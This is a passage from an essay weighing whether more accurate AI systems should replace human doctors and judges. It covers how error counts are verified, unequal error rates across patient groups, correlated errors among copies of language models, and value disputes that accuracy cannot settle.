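The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. It also treats the number of errors as fixed, although accountability may change it. Doctors might make more than 200 errors if they could not lose their licences, and the machine might make more than 120 if nobody had to investigate its failures.

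### Who counts the errors?

Somebody has to establish that the machine made 120 errors, and that person can make mistakes or lie. If the only evidence comes from the supplier, patients are relying on a claim that nobody independent has checked. The accuracy-first view therefore still requires some people to be accountable, even if the decision-maker isn't.

Comparing the error rates of humans and machines takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 1.2% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need roughly 3,900 cases decided by humans and 3,900 by the machine. A medical screening programme can supply that many within months. In court cases, experts would also have to agree on the right answer in each case before anyone could count the errors.

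Courts may not be collecting the right evidence. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review that found the justice system was measuring whether AI made its operations more efficient, but not whether it helped people with their legal problems. A court could use AI to halve its waiting times without finding out whether its decisions had got worse.

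A prediction can also be accurate but unsuitable for the decision at hand. London discusses a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It correctly rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Their risk was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home, patients with asthma might have died for lack of intensive care.

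Better institutions could deal with most of these problems. A regulator could require independent trials for each use, make suppliers report failures, punish anyone who reports false results, and question the people who ran the trials. Most human decisions get less scrutiny than that. For example, few patients can find out how often their own doctor misses a diagnosis.

### Who bears the errors?

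Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the example don't speak English well. The humans make errors in 2% of cases in both groups, or 20 errors among these 1,000 people and 180 among the others. The machine makes 60 errors in each group. Its overall error rate is still lower, but its rate for people with limited English is 6%, three times the humans' rate.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted medical costs, and its predictions were fairly accurate. But less money had been spent on treating Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

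Measuring error rates separately for each group would reveal such problems, if testers knew which groups to check. Once a hospital knows where its software fails, it can send those cases to people. In the invented example, having humans decide the cases of people with limited English and the machine decide the rest would produce 80 errors, fewer than either would make alone.

Sometimes there won't be enough doctors or interpreters to do that. The hospital then has to decide whether 80 fewer errors overall justify 40 more among people who already get worse care. Even perfect measurements can't settle this, because it depends on which values matter most. Under Moor's own exception, people would have to decide it.

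### The same mistake in every clinic

A doctor with a mistaken belief about two drugs endangers her own patients, but software with the same error endangers patients in all 500 clinics that use it. An error repeated across clinics is easier to spot, and one update can correct it everywhere. Until someone fixes it, though, a patient who goes to another clinic for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

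*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a language model fail together. Each copy predicted the answers to 50 questions. Across four model families, errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

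A correlation of 0.68 would make appeals much less effective. Suppose everyone who loses before the machine in the invented example can have a second copy decide the case again, and the two copies' errors are correlated to this degree. Each copy has an error rate of 1.2%. If their errors were unrelated, the second copy would repeat only one or two of the 120 errors. With the correlation, it would repeat about 82. Only about 38 victims, or 32%, would get the right answer on appeal, which is close to the 30% that made the humans preferable when remedies work well.

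Checking a model's decisions with a different company's model should help, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A human who looked at the case afresh would probably be a better check, provided she didn't simply defer to the machine.

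Correlated errors can make the more accurate decision-maker the worse choice for society. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring system can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet produce worse results overall than less accurate evaluators who make different mistakes. Their example was employers choosing from the same applicants, where one firm can hire a good candidate whom another overlooked. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion may find a doctor who catches what the first one missed.

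Hospitals and courts could reduce the danger by keeping some human decision-makers, trying updates in a few places first, and sending appeals to people who haven't seen the machine's answer. These measures cost money, so a fair comparison between machines and humans should include that cost.

### What accuracy can't settle

In some legal disputes, people disagree about what counts as an error. New York's bail law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Many judges apparently also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. If the statute sets the standard, the algorithm in Kleinberg's study did better partly because it considered only that risk of missing court. Posner and Saran point out that one could also see the judges as sensibly protecting the public from a badly designed law. More data on missed court dates won't settle which view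 is right.

Posner and Saran reach a similar conclusion about their war crimes experiment, writing that there is "no objective standard" for judging whether the model or the judges decided better. Matching human judges wouldn't solve the problem. If judges often have reasons they leave out of their opinions, a program that imitated them perfectly would also have to hide the real reasons for its decisions. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

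Volokh's panel would at least produce an answer, but the answer would depend on who sat on the panel. Retired prosecutors might choose a different program to sentence burglars than retired defence lawyers would. If a legislature selected the panel openly, voters could more easily challenge the choice of values, though that choice would still not be a question of accuracy.

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) argue that using AI to decide cases will affect the values by which people judge the law, especially where they now expect discretionary moral judgment. If the public came to care more about consistency and less about mercy, machines would look like better judges even if their rulings hadn't changed.

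Other objections would remain even if everybody agreed on the right answer. The retired British judge Lord Sumption thinks AI should never displace the "fundamentally human role of judging", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. People who believe in role-reversibility would reject a flawless machine because nobody could put it on trial. Moor himself distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people could make a president's decisions competently, but only the election winner has the power to make them.

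Supporters of the accuracy-first view can still ask how many extra errors are acceptable in return for human decisions. In the invented example, keeping the humans results in 80 extra errors in every 10,000 decisions, before any remedies. Someone facing prison might accept a slightly higher risk of a wrong sentence to have a human judge, but he would be accepting it for himself. A hospital that insists on human radiologists accepts the risk on behalf of its patients, most of whom will never meet the radiologist.
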